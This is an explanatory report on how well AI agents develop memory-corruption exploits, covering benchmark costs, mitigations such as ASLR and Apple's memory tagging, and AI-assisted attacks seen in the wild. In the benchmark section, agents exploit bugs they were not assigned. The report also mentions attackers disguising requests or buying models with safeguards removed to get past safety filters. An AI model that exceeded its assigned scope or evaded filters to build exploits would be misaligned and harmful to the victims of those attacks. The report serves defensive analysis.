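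## Agents compared with human exploit developers

A survival rate measures how much mitigations hinder an agent, but not whether they hinder it more than they would a person. Testing that would require giving human experts the same bugs, tools and time limit, which ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Heelan's experiment did not do. Existing comparisons are indirect, and most concern exploitation as a whole rather than bypassing a particular mitigation.

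### Why a human baseline is hard to get

At two hours per task, ExploitGym's 898 tasks would take one expert 1,796 hours, or about 45 working weeks. Even then, the result might not be very informative, because two hours may be too short for anyone to exploit an unfamiliar bug in V8 or the Linux kernel. A more sensible test would give experts a few dozen of the bugs, allow several days for each, and record how long each success took. Comparing results with mitigations on and off would require two groups of experts, because a person, unlike an agent, can't start the second run with no memory of the first.

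Wang and colleagues took the kernelCTF bugs in ExploitGym from a collection of successful exploits, so the human success rate on them is 100 percent. This rate is a poor baseline for comparing agents with people, because nobody counted the bugs that experts tried and gave up on. The experts also chose their own targets and had no two-hour limit.

Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 193 kernel tasks come from kernelCTF or how many of those the agents solved, so the agents' success rate on kernelCTF tasks can only be roughly bounded. With mitigations off, GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks in total, so it solved at most 22 percent of the kernelCTF tasks if there were 100 of them, or at most 73 percent if there were 30.

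### What an exploit costs

Costs are easier to compare, at least on the agents' side. In the main ExploitBench test, according to Lee and Brumley, Mythos Preview's runs cost $203.93 on average. It had three runs on each of 41 bugs, or 123 in total, and reached code execution on 18 bugs. The cost in dollars per exploited bug was therefore

$$\frac{123 \times 203.93}{18} \approx 1{,}394$$

This figure is an average that includes failed runs but not the researchers' time or the cost of building the test environment. The next few bugs cost much more. Another 123 runs, with prompts to keep going, cost an average of $298.59 each. Cheng and colleagues report that the two sets of runs together reached code execution on 21 bugs, so the second set added three bugs for about $36,700, or $12,200 each. Re-running only the 23 bugs that the first set left unsolved would have cost about $6,900 per new bug,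 at the same average cost per run.

A cheaper model doesn't necessarily produce cheaper exploits. GPT-5.5 cost about $10 per run in Codex, so its 123 runs cost roughly $1,230 in total and exploited one bug. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a higher total of about $3,075. It suggests that OpenAI could close the gap with Mythos Preview by spending more on computing power. But when Lee and Brumley's software prompted GPT-5.5 to continue, the cost rose from $51 to $67 per run and the model didn't reach code execution on any bug.

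ExploitGym shows the same difference between the price of a run and the price of an exploit. The table's second column gives the average cost of a successful run. The last two columns give the cost and time of all 898 runs divided by the number of bugs the model exploited. All the runs had mitigations off.

| Model | Cost of a successful run | Cost per exploited bug | Agent hours per exploited bug |
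|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $23 | $259 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12 | $423 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $9 | $436 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9 | $675 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8 | $1,303 | 67 |
| GLM-5.1 | $4 | $1,435 | 442 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 10 |

GLM-5.1 had the cheapest successful runs and the most expensive exploits, because it succeeded only four times.

### Why a bounty is not a labour cost

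These costs can't be compared directly with the $10,000 that Google pays for a V8 exploit through its v8CTF program, because that amount is a reward and doesn't measure what a person spends developing the exploit. The reward is about seven times Mythos Preview's cost of $1,400 per bug.

As with kernelCTF, Google sets the size of the reward, which needn't match the work required. It also pays only for the first valid exploit for a given bug and V8 version. Suppose an expert values their time at $100 an hour and has a one in four chance of being first. A $10,000 reward is then worth $2,500 on average, enough to cover 25 hours of work. If the exploit takes 100 hours, the labour costs $10,000 whether or not Google pays. People may still do the work at a loss for the publicity, a research paper or the practice.

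A v8CTF exploit also has to meet conditions that ExploitBench doesn't impose. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (Lee and Yun, 2024) says it must succeed more than 80 percent of the time and run in under five minutes on average. It also has to capture a flag from Google's servers. ExploitBench uses a fixed build of V8, and Lee and Brumley say they don't grade whether an exploit would work when the exact version is uncertain, or the work of making it usable by an attacker.

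At $100 an hour, the $1,400 that Mythos Preview costs per exploited V8 bug would pay for 14 hours of an expert's time. The agent is therefore cheaper if the expert would need more than 14 hours per exploited bug, including time spent on bugs that came to nothing. That seems likely for most experts, but nobody has measured it. The comparison could also vary a lot from bug to bug. On one WebAssembly bug, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs at a median cost of $43, which would pay for less than half an hour of the expert's time.

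### How long exploits take

Human attackers have often needed weeks to exploit a known bug. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 used about nine hours of running time per exploited bug, including time spent on failed attempts.

These figures aren't a fair comparison. A calendar month may include only a few days of work, or none if nobody was interested in the bug at first. GPT-5.5 also had an input that triggered each bug and no mitigations to bypass.

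Anthropic's test is closer to what an attacker does with a new patch. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working code-execution exploits for eight of them without human help. Anthropic argues that exploit development used to be the step that depended most on scarce expertise, and that this bottleneck has largely gone, but says that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time.

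Agents can also finish sooner because many copies can run at once. Lee and Brumley estimate that all the runs in one of their test conditions could finish in a few hours, given enough simultaneous access to the models. A company could also hire more human experts to work in parallel, but it couldn't hire a hundred of them for just a few hours.

Larger projects still take days. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW took six days to build a Chrome attack with AI assistance in a research project. The attack combined three bugs, which Google has fixed, and ran code on Windows. Because a team and an AI model worked together, the six days don't show how long either people or agents would take alone.

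The human in such a team may not need to be an expert. Anthropic says that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a remote code execution bug and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Anthropic doesn't say how many similar requests failed. Still, an engineer with no security background would be unlikely to manage this alone in any reasonable time, so the model substituted for expertise as well as saving time.

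### The exploit that experts thought was too complex

The best evidence on exploit quality comes from CVE-2023-6702, a V8 vulnerability that people had already exploited. Haein Lee and Insu Yun of KAIST described their exploit in a 2024 talk. According to Cheng and colleagues, the publicly known exploits depended partly on luck. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time.

Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had once discussed the same plan with the v8CTF exploit's original author, but they dismissed it as too complex. Lee writes that Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly", although no information about the technique was public.

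An exploit that works 85 percent of the time would fail about 15 times if tried once on each of 100 real victims, compared with about once for an exploit that works 99 percent of the time.

The case shows that the model could carry out a long and delicate plan, but not that the experts couldn't have. They had thought of the plan themselves, and they already had a working exploit, which must have succeeded more than 80 percent of the time if Google accepted it. They therefore had little reason to work for weeks on a better one, whereas an agent can try the harder plan for a few hundred dollars.

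Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, says that Mythos Preview often went further than human experts had publicly demonstrated. Human experts may have gone further in private, because people who sell exploits or use them for spying have good reasons not to publish their best work. The Decoder also reports that the model reproduced CVE-2024-0519, a bug that human researchers had failed to reproduce for over a year.

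These are the most impressive cases from a set of 41 bugs, and Lee's overall judgement is more modest. He has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, and after reading the model's transcripts one by one, he compared it to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. This is one person's opinion, and he helped build the benchmark, but no other published comparison comes from an expert who examined the agent's work in such detail. Lee and Brumley also mention cases where Mythos Preview got much more from a bug than experienced exploit developers had predicted.

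### Giving up, switching bugs and carrying on

An exploit developer has to decide when a bug isn't worth more effort, and agents differ widely in how they decide this. Claude Opus 4.7 often judged a bug unexploitable and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each ExploitGym task, compared with 102 minutes for Mythos Preview.

Stopping early is sometimes reasonable, since some of the bugs probably are unexploitable and Opus 4.7's exploits cost a third as much on average as those of the more persistent Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 exploited only seven bugs. Wang and colleagues' figures on how the models' successes overlap imply that the seven models together exploited 190 different bugs within two hours. Opus 4.7 therefore failed on at least 183 bugs that another model exploited, though some of those failures had causes other than stopping early.

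Other agents kept going by attacking something else. The table shows how often each model captured the secret flag in ExploitGym and whether it used the assigned bug to do so.

| Model | Flags captured | Using the assigned bug | Using another bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
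| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Over a third of the captured flags came from bugs the agent had not been assigned. Usually the agent found a more powerful bug nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, it decided the assigned bug was a dead end and looked for another by reading the source code or, in a few cases, by feeding the program generated inputs until it broke.

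A human attacker would also switch to an easier bug, since the victim is compromised either way. The number of flags captured is therefore closer to what matters in an attack than the number of assigned bugs exploited, and the two strongest models differ much less on it. Mythos Preview exploited 31 percent more assigned bugs than GPT-5.5 but captured only 8 percent more flags. However, ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, uses old versions of its targets, and an agent attacking a fully updated program would probably find fewer easy alternatives.

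This habit also matters for mitigations, because a defence that makes one bug unusable may only send the agent to another that it doesn't cover. ExploitGym's survival rates don't capture this, because an agent that switches to a different bug when mitigations are on counts as having failed.

Wang and colleagues tested persistence more directly by giving two models up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 exploits within 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still gaining exploits well after two hours and never reached a clear plateau. Counting these longer runs, at least one model had exploited 239 bugs, up from 190. Mythos Preview must have exploited nearly all of the 49 additional bugs, although it may have succeeded on some because it had a second attempt rather than more time.

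The six-hour runs used the main setup, with mitigations off. They show that a strong agent can use more time to deal with difficult bugs, but not that more time would get it past ASLR or the heap sandbox. Six hours is less than one working day, and human teams sometimes spend months on a browser attack. An agent that stops making progress after 30 minutes has a clear disadvantage against a patient expert, but the test ended too soon to tell whether Mythos Preview has the same disadvantage.

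Telling an agent to persist doesn't always help. In ExploitBench, when prompted to keep going, Mythos Preview escaped the heap sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but reached code execution on 16 instead of 18. The number of bugs on which Gemini 3.1 Pro gained a primitive inside the sandbox fell from 16 to eight, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early.

### AI-built exploits in real attacks

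Criminals and spies have started using AI to write exploits, but the best-documented cases don't involve memory corruption. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google linked a criminal group's zero-day exploit to AI. The exploit let someone with a stolen password bypass two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool. It worked because the developer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the program, which The Next Web specifies was a logic flaw, not a memory-corruption bug. Google and the tool's developers disclosed the flaw before the group could carry out its planned mass attack.

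By November, Google had found an attack system that worked without human involvement, which it announced in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), the system, called exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identifies what the patch fixed, then writes and runs an exploit. Google found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims.

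This is the same N-day work that ExploitBench tests, but on much easier targets. Many bugs in web applications let an attacker run commands directly, without leaking an address or building a primitive, so ASLR, stack canaries and CFI don't apply.

The attacks on PaperCut, a program for managing printers, were similar. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) describes two flaws that attackers combined in August 2026. One let them skip the login, and the other involved how the program loads code while it runs. Four days after the flaws became public, a campaign that probably used AI was attacking hundreds of organisations, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

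On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. Attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations. Help Net Security says such tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, and Google notes that the intrusions still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. The agents speed up these attacks but also leave traces that make the attacks easier to detect.

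Google's count of zero-day exploits rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August. These totals don't show how many exploits involved AI or memory corruption, so they don't establish whether agents are getting past mitigations in real attacks. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

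Attackers may already be using memory-corruption exploits that no one has recognised as AI-built. Google spotted the AI's involvement in the May exploit partly because the script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both of which a more careful attacker would have deleted.

The lack of documented cases may also reflect which models attackers can use. Researchers ran the main laboratory tests with safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned on OpenAI's ordinary filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters stopped 88 percent of its runs before it used any tools, and the rest while it was gathering information. That test used the standard prompt, though, and an attacker might disguise the request. Criminals can also look for less restricted models. IT-Administrator reports that underground markets sell access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million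 tokens, including models with their safeguards disabled.

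## Whether cheap labour defeats mitigations that rely on effort

Mitigations that rely on effort protect a program by using up the attacker's time. When only people could write exploits, much of this protection came from the weeks of expert work an exploit required. If an agent can do that work overnight for a few hundred dollars, that part of the protection may disappear.

### Three versions of the argument

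Carlini and colleagues say that models such as Mythos Preview "might require reexamining" defences that make exploitation tedious but not impossible, because models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that impose hard barriers to stay important.

Mathias Payer, who co-wrote the *Eternal War in Memory* survey, writes in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) that agents "render tedious mitigations useless", because an agent can keep improving an exploit by itself until it turns a simple crash into a complete attack. He expects exploits to become a cheap commodity.

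Heelan writes about attackers rather than mitigations. He thinks we should start assuming that what limits how many exploits a state or criminal group can develop will soon be not the number of hackers it employs but its "token throughput over time", or how much text its models can process and generate in a given period. He adds that nothing is certain, but that he would rather prepare for this and be wrong than be caught unprepared.

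Defenders have little reason to keep tedious mitigations if they are useless, as Payer claims. But if tokens are the limit, as Heelan claims, a mitigation that makes each exploit use five times as many tokens still cuts the number of exploits a group can produce to a fifth.

Payer's point about gradual improvement helps explain why tedious work can become cheap. Suppose an exploit needs five steps, and each attempt at a step costs $10 and succeeds one time in ten. If the agent keeps every finished step, the average cost is $100 per step, or $500 in total. If it had to start over after every failure, the average cost would be about $1.1 million. Adding a sixth step would raise the $500 to $600, and the $1.1 million to about $11 million.

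An agent working on its own copy of the target is usually in the first situation, so a mitigation that requires one more solvable step adds to the total effort but doesn't multiply it.

### Why extra steps still stop many agents

The arithmetic holds only if the agent eventually completes every step, and current agents often don't. Suppose an agent has a fixed budget for each bug, and mitigations add two steps to the exploit. The table shows how many of its exploits would still work, depending on how often it completes each extra step within the budget.

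| Chance of completing each extra step | Exploits that survive two extra steps | Increase in cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 25% | 4 times |
| 30% | 9% | 11 times |

Extra steps therefore hinder weak agents much more than strong ones. The ExploitGym results fit this pattern, since mitigations removed 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 94 percent of GPT-5.4's. The poster by Fujiwara and colleagues also fits it. Agents there made the least progress at the address leak, a step that exists mainly because of ASLR.

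Wang and colleagues conclude that standard mitigations remain effective barriers, because the mitigations removed most of the exploits in every category. But they think current mitigations are probably not enough by themselves to stop attacks by AI, and they warn against treating the unreliability of today's agents as a lasting guarantee of safety.

That warning matters because mitigations add less effort as agents improve. In the same table, they multiply the effort of an exploit by four for an agent that completes half of the extra steps, but by only 1.2 for one that completes 90 percent. Payer could therefore be right about later agents even if mitigations stop most exploits by current ones. However, improvement doesn't help with an impossible step, such as finding a leak in a program that doesn't have one.

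### What mitigations add to the cost of an exploit

A simple model puts a price on this. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who keeps trying pays on average

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

for each success. The formula includes the failures, which are easy to forget. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The other runs weren't all wasted, as they produced several dozen more findings.

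If mitigations reduce the success rate from $p$ to $Sp$, where $S$ is the survival rate, and attempts cost the same as before, the cost per exploit becomes

$$\frac{c}{Sp} = \frac{1}{S} \times \frac{c}{p}$$

The mitigations therefore multiply the cost by $1/S$. The table applies this to the two strongest models in ExploitGym.

| Target | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 4.3 times | 7.1 times |
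| V8 | 2.2 times | 9.0 times |
| Linux kernel | 4.0 times | 2.8 times |
| All tasks | 3.5 times | 5.7 times |

The totals are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95 percent ranges are 2.8 to 4.5 times for Mythos Preview and 4.0 to 8.5 times for GPT-5.5. The kernel figures are based on only three and eight surviving exploits.

For GPT-5.5, the average cost per exploited bug would rise from $259 to about $1,480. An attacker who expects to steal only a few hundred dollars might give up at that price, but the increase would be negligible to a spy agency. According to Apple, the companies that sell spyware to governments use exploit chains that cost millions of dollars.

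### How far prices would have to fall

The mitigations removed a share $1 - S$ of the exploits, and the price of an attempt has to fall by the same share to cancel their effect. That share is 71 percent for Mythos Preview and 82.5 percent for GPT-5.5. If the price of running a given model halved every year, it would fall that far in about 22 months for Mythos Preview and 30 months for GPT-5.5.

A better model can have the same effect sooner. With mitigations on, GPT-5.4 exploited three bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 21. GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt ($34.55 on average, compared with $25.43), but it succeeded so much more often that each successful exploit cost less.

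| Model | Cost per exploit, mitigations off | Cost per exploit, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $423 | $7,612 |
| GPT-5.5 | $259 | $1,477 |

With mitigations on, the cost per exploit fell by 81 percent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, almost as much as mitigations had added to GPT-5.5's cost. The size of the fall is very uncertain because GPT-5.4 produced only three exploits. If it had produced six, the fall would have been 61 percent. GPT-5.5 with mitigations on still cost 3.5 times as much per exploit as GPT-5.4 with them off, so the newer model did not fully offset the mitigations.

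### What the cost model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is the difference between friction and a hard barrier, which an average can't show. Suppose an agent can reliably exploit 100 bugs with mitigations off. One mitigation cuts its chance of success to 29 percent on every bug. Another has no effect on 29 of the bugs and makes the other 71 impossible to exploit. The average survival rate is 29 percent in both cases, so under the model both mitigations multiply the cost by about 3.5.

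But the two mitigations would perform very differently against an attacker who could pay for more attempts. After ten attempts at each bug, the agent would have exploited about 97 of the 100 bugs under the first mitigation and still only 29 under the second. Wang and colleagues made one attempt per task with mitigations on, so their results fit either case or, more likely, a mixture. Repeating the failed attempts many times would show how much of the protection depends on the attacker's budget.

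The assumption that attempts cost the same is also doubtful. In CyberBinGym, runs against hardened programs cost slightly less on average than the original successful runs, but nearly all failed and may have stopped early. Heelan's hardest configuration used about eight times as many tokens as his easiest. If mitigations doubled the average cost of an attempt and also reduced the success rate, GPT-5.5's multiplier would rise from 5.7 to 11.4.

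Other problems could make the estimate too high. If Mythos Preview could repeat only 80 percent of its successes under the same conditions, the mitigations would have multiplied its costs by 2.8, not 3.5. The estimate also assumes that an agent would have failed the same tasks with mitigations on as it did with them off, although it might have solved a few on a second attempt.

The model covers only the cost of writing the exploit. If the rest of the attack costs $10,000, raising the exploit's cost from $259 to $1,480 makes the whole attack only 12 percent more expensive. The same mitigations raise the total by a larger percentage in cheap attacks on many victims, where the exploit is most of the cost.

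### Guessing against a live target

Paying for more agents helps an attacker most when the agents can work on private copies of the target, because they can crash those copies without anyone noticing. Once the exploit runs against the real target, each failure may crash the service or alert its owner, and adding agents doesn't make that less likely.

Suppose each try against the live target succeeds with probability $p$. If a try fails, there is a probability $d$ that the owner notices and ends the attack. Otherwise the target restarts with new random values and the attacker tries again. The chance $Q$ that the attacker eventually succeeds is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing unnoticed and succeeding later:

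$$Q = p + (1-p)(1-d)Q, \quad \text{so} \quad Q = \frac{p}{p + d - pd}$$

The price of an attempt doesn't appear in this formula. The table shows the result for different numbers of random bits.

| Bits to guess | Chance per try | Success if the owner notices 10% of failures | Success if the owner notices 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 40% | 87% |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 28 | 1 in 268 million | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 2.7 million |

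An attacker has to guess 9 bits to locate the Linux kernel's code and 28 bits to locate a shared library. Under ASLR, an attacker who can change just two bytes of a pointer has to guess only 4 bits. Randomness gives far less protection against an attacker who can use that kind of shortcut, or on a server whose owner ignores crashes.

An attacker who doesn't care which victim is compromised can also try an exploit once on each of many machines. Across 1,000 machines, this would succeed on about 62 if the exploit had to guess four bits, but almost certainly on none if it had to guess 28. So a mitigation that would probably protect one person targeted by spyware may not do much against a criminal who attacks everyone running the same software.

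Benchmarks give little information about live attacks, since ExploitGym's unlimited resets mean a wrong guess against a live target has almost as little penalty as a mistake made offline. Heelan says his own experiment has the same limitation. He suggests watching for companies that successfully sell agents to run live computer systems without engineers, because that job, like a live intrusion, involves mistakes that can't be undone. General-purpose models that could do it would be more likely to manage a live intrusion too.

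### How memory tagging works

Memory tagging makes the attacker guess early in the attack, on the live target. Arm published its version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in 2019. The processor keeps a 4-bit tag for each 16-byte block of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* (2026). At 4 bits for every 128, the tags take up about 3 percent as much space as the memory they protect.

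When a program allocates memory, the memory manager gives the new object a tag and puts the same tag in the pointer. Each time the program uses the pointer, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, the program crashes and the system records the error.

Suppose the photo server keeps each caption in its own heap object, and a caption runs past the end of its object into the next one. The memory manager can give neighbouring objects different tags, so the processor stops the first write into the neighbour. To catch a use-after-free, the memory manager changes the tag when it reuses the space. The old pointer still has the old tag, so using it causes a crash.

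A 4-bit tag has 16 possible values, so an attacker's pointer with an unrelated random tag will match 1 time in 16, and the processor will catch the error about 94 percent of the time. An exploit that must pass two independent checks succeeds 1 time in 256, and one that must pass three succeeds 1 time in 4,096.

Tagging therefore always blocks some attacks and blocks others only by chance. An overflow into a neighbour with a different tag fails however often the attacker tries. Tagging never catches an overflow inside a single object, because the whole object has one tag. If the photo server stored the caption and its length in the same object, the attacker could still overwrite the length.

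### The speculative leaks

Like a stack canary, a tag protects memory only while the attacker doesn't know it. Modern processors can reveal the tag through speculative execution, in which the processor predicts what the program will do next and starts doing it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can still leave small timing differences that an attacker can measure.

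If the timing depends on whether a tag matched, the attacker can test tags during speculative execution. A wrong tag doesn't crash the program, because the processor discards the work before the mismatch counts as an error. The attacker can try all 16 values, find the right one and then use it in a real memory access. In the earlier formula, $d$ becomes zero and the attacker eventually succeeds.

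Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) cites the TikTag and StickyTags research as evidence that Google's Pixel phones had this weakness. According to Apple, attackers could use it to bypass MTE in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Apple is describing a competitor's product, but its own first version of pointer authentication similarly leaked timing differences that could reveal a valid signature.

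### What Apple changed

Apple decided that the original MTE was too weak to use as a defence and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) combines the enhanced tags with changes to its processors and operating systems. It shipped with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025 and is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple later brought it to Macs with the M5 chip.

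One change is that Apple uses only the MTE mode that reports a bad access immediately. The other mode reports it a little later, which gives an attacker time to act before the program stops. The immediate mode puts more load on the processor.

The original MTE didn't check access to untagged memory, such as global variables, so an attacker could get around the tags by using an overflow to change a program's settings there. The enhanced version also requires code that reaches untagged memory from a tagged region to have that region's tag.

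Apple also tried to keep the tags secret. It designed its chips so that tag values don't affect speculative execution, and it frequently restarts the generator that picks the tags so that attackers can't predict them. A third measure deals with Spectre variant 1, a long-standing way to leak data through speculation. Apple says attackers would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to have more than a 95 percent chance of a usable leak, unless one of those pieces is related to the bug they're exploiting.

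Besides using tags, Apple's memory managers keep objects of different types on separate pages, which makes it harder to replace a released object with one of another type. Since this separation protects against attacks between groups of types, Apple uses tags mainly for small objects within each group. This design reduces the overhead of checking tags and gives older iPhones, which don't support them, part of the protection.

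Apple's security researchers attacked the design for five years. They tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones, but couldn't make any of them work, even after swapping in different bugs. They also looked at newer bugs that seemed most likely to survive. A few kinds of memory corruption still got through, including overflows inside a single object, but Apple describes these as rare and too unreliable for a successful exploit.

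Apple evaluated MIE, its own product, using human attackers, but the way the exploit chains failed is still relevant to agents. If an attacker can replace a blocked bug with another, cheap labour can keep supplying replacements. But Apple's researchers found that MIE blocked so many steps that new bugs didn't help. Even so, Apple's stated goal is to make spyware "immensely more expensive" to develop, and agents reduce that cost.

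### An AI-assisted exploit against MIE

Calif announced in May 2026 that it had built what it believes is the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with MIE. The exploit starts from an ordinary user account on an M5 Mac and ends with root access. It uses two vulnerabilities and changes only data, so it doesn't need to redirect the kernel's execution.

Calif's researchers found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit on 1 May. Mythos Preview helped throughout, including with finding the bugs. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that bypassing a new mitigation without human help was harder, and human experts helped with that part.

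Calif explained in July, in *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, that the two bugs were an information leak and a type confusion. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6. Calif calls the pair especially powerful, so the same team might have needed much longer with ordinary bugs. No one has repeated the work with MIE off or without Mythos Preview, so it is impossible to say how much of the week MIE added or how much time the model saved.

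The exploit shows that MIE can be beaten in days under favourable conditions, but not that an agent can do it alone. Calif invited people and AI systems to build their own exploit from the same two bugs, and at least one agent tried. Suiche (2026) published the agent's own account of the attempt in *Calif MIE, Part I*. The agent used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In five days it gained some ability to read and write kernel memory, but it did not reach root.

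According to the account, the main obstacle was a missing address that the agent needed to get past KASLR, not the memory tags. Most of the work took place on a virtual machine, so the attempt wasn't a proper test of tagging. A person reviewed the agent's work and told it when to change direction, although he didn't make the technical choices. Kimi K3 is also well behind the strongest models, so its one failed attempt doesn't show what a stronger model could do.

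MIE may protect against agents partly because it is new. Payer notes that current models learned from contest solutions, research papers and conference talks about exploitation. In ExploitGym, the agents that escaped V8's heap sandbox used gaps that were already public. As researchers publish ways past MIE, later models can learn from them, and a step that needed an expert in May 2026 may become routine. Apple can respond by closing each gap, and Calif says Apple keeps strengthening its mitigations.

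In October 2026, iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that researchers had bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) in an iPhone jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on the phone, and that Apple had responded with an update.

### Memory-safe languages

In the cost model, a mitigation makes each memory bug more expensive to exploit, while a memory-safe language such as Rust or Swift prevents most of these bugs. Cheaper labour doesn't weaken the language's protection, because an agent can't exploit a bug that doesn't exist.

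Apple created Swift and uses it to write new code and rewrite selected components. The rest of its software still contains a lot of older code, which is one reason Apple built MIE.

Memory-safe languages also let programmers bypass their protections. Rust lets them use raw pointers in code marked `unsafe`, and Java and Python have similar features. Some software can't avoid this, such as a virtual machine monitor, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine and has to work directly with hardware and raw memory.

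Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory bug in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The bug was in one of the few marked sections where the code can use raw pointers. Malicious software inside a virtual machine could use it to write to the host's memory and easily crash the host, but the model couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Confining raw pointers to these sections had not removed every bug, though it does give reviewers and attackers much less code to search.

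A memory-safe language also doesn't prevent logic errors. Mythos Preview found several ways to bypass logins in web applications and gain administrator rights without a password. These flaws and the JIT bugs in V8 are logic errors, and rewriting the same logic in Rust would preserve them.

### How software makers have responded

Browser and operating-system makers, such as Mozilla and the Linux developers, have responded to agents mainly by fixing the bugs that agents find. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before others had equally capable models.

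Fixing bugs complements mitigations by removing the easy alternatives an agent would turn to when a mitigation blocks its first choice, but it doesn't change how the mitigations work. MIE is the most ambitious new mitigation of the past few years. Apple designed it between 2020 and 2025 with spyware companies in mind, not agents, and didn't mention AI in its announcement.

Google has been slower than Apple to make memory tagging universal. At the time of Apple's announcement, Google offered MTE on Android to people who joined a program for high-risk users. An attacker who can choose among many victims will mostly find phones without MTE.

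Agents have also given developers a better way to check existing mitigations. Carlini and colleagues say they might have assumed from the source code that stack canaries made the FreeBSD overflow unexploitable. They noticed the missing canary only because Mythos Preview wrote an exploit. Developers can often close such a gap by changing a compiler setting, which takes far less work than designing a new defence.

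Other developers could also make larger changes that close a whole route of attack, as Mozilla did when it froze the prototypes in Firefox's privileged process. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers plan for autonomous exploitation when they design defences, but neither Apple nor Mozilla originally designed its defence to counter it.
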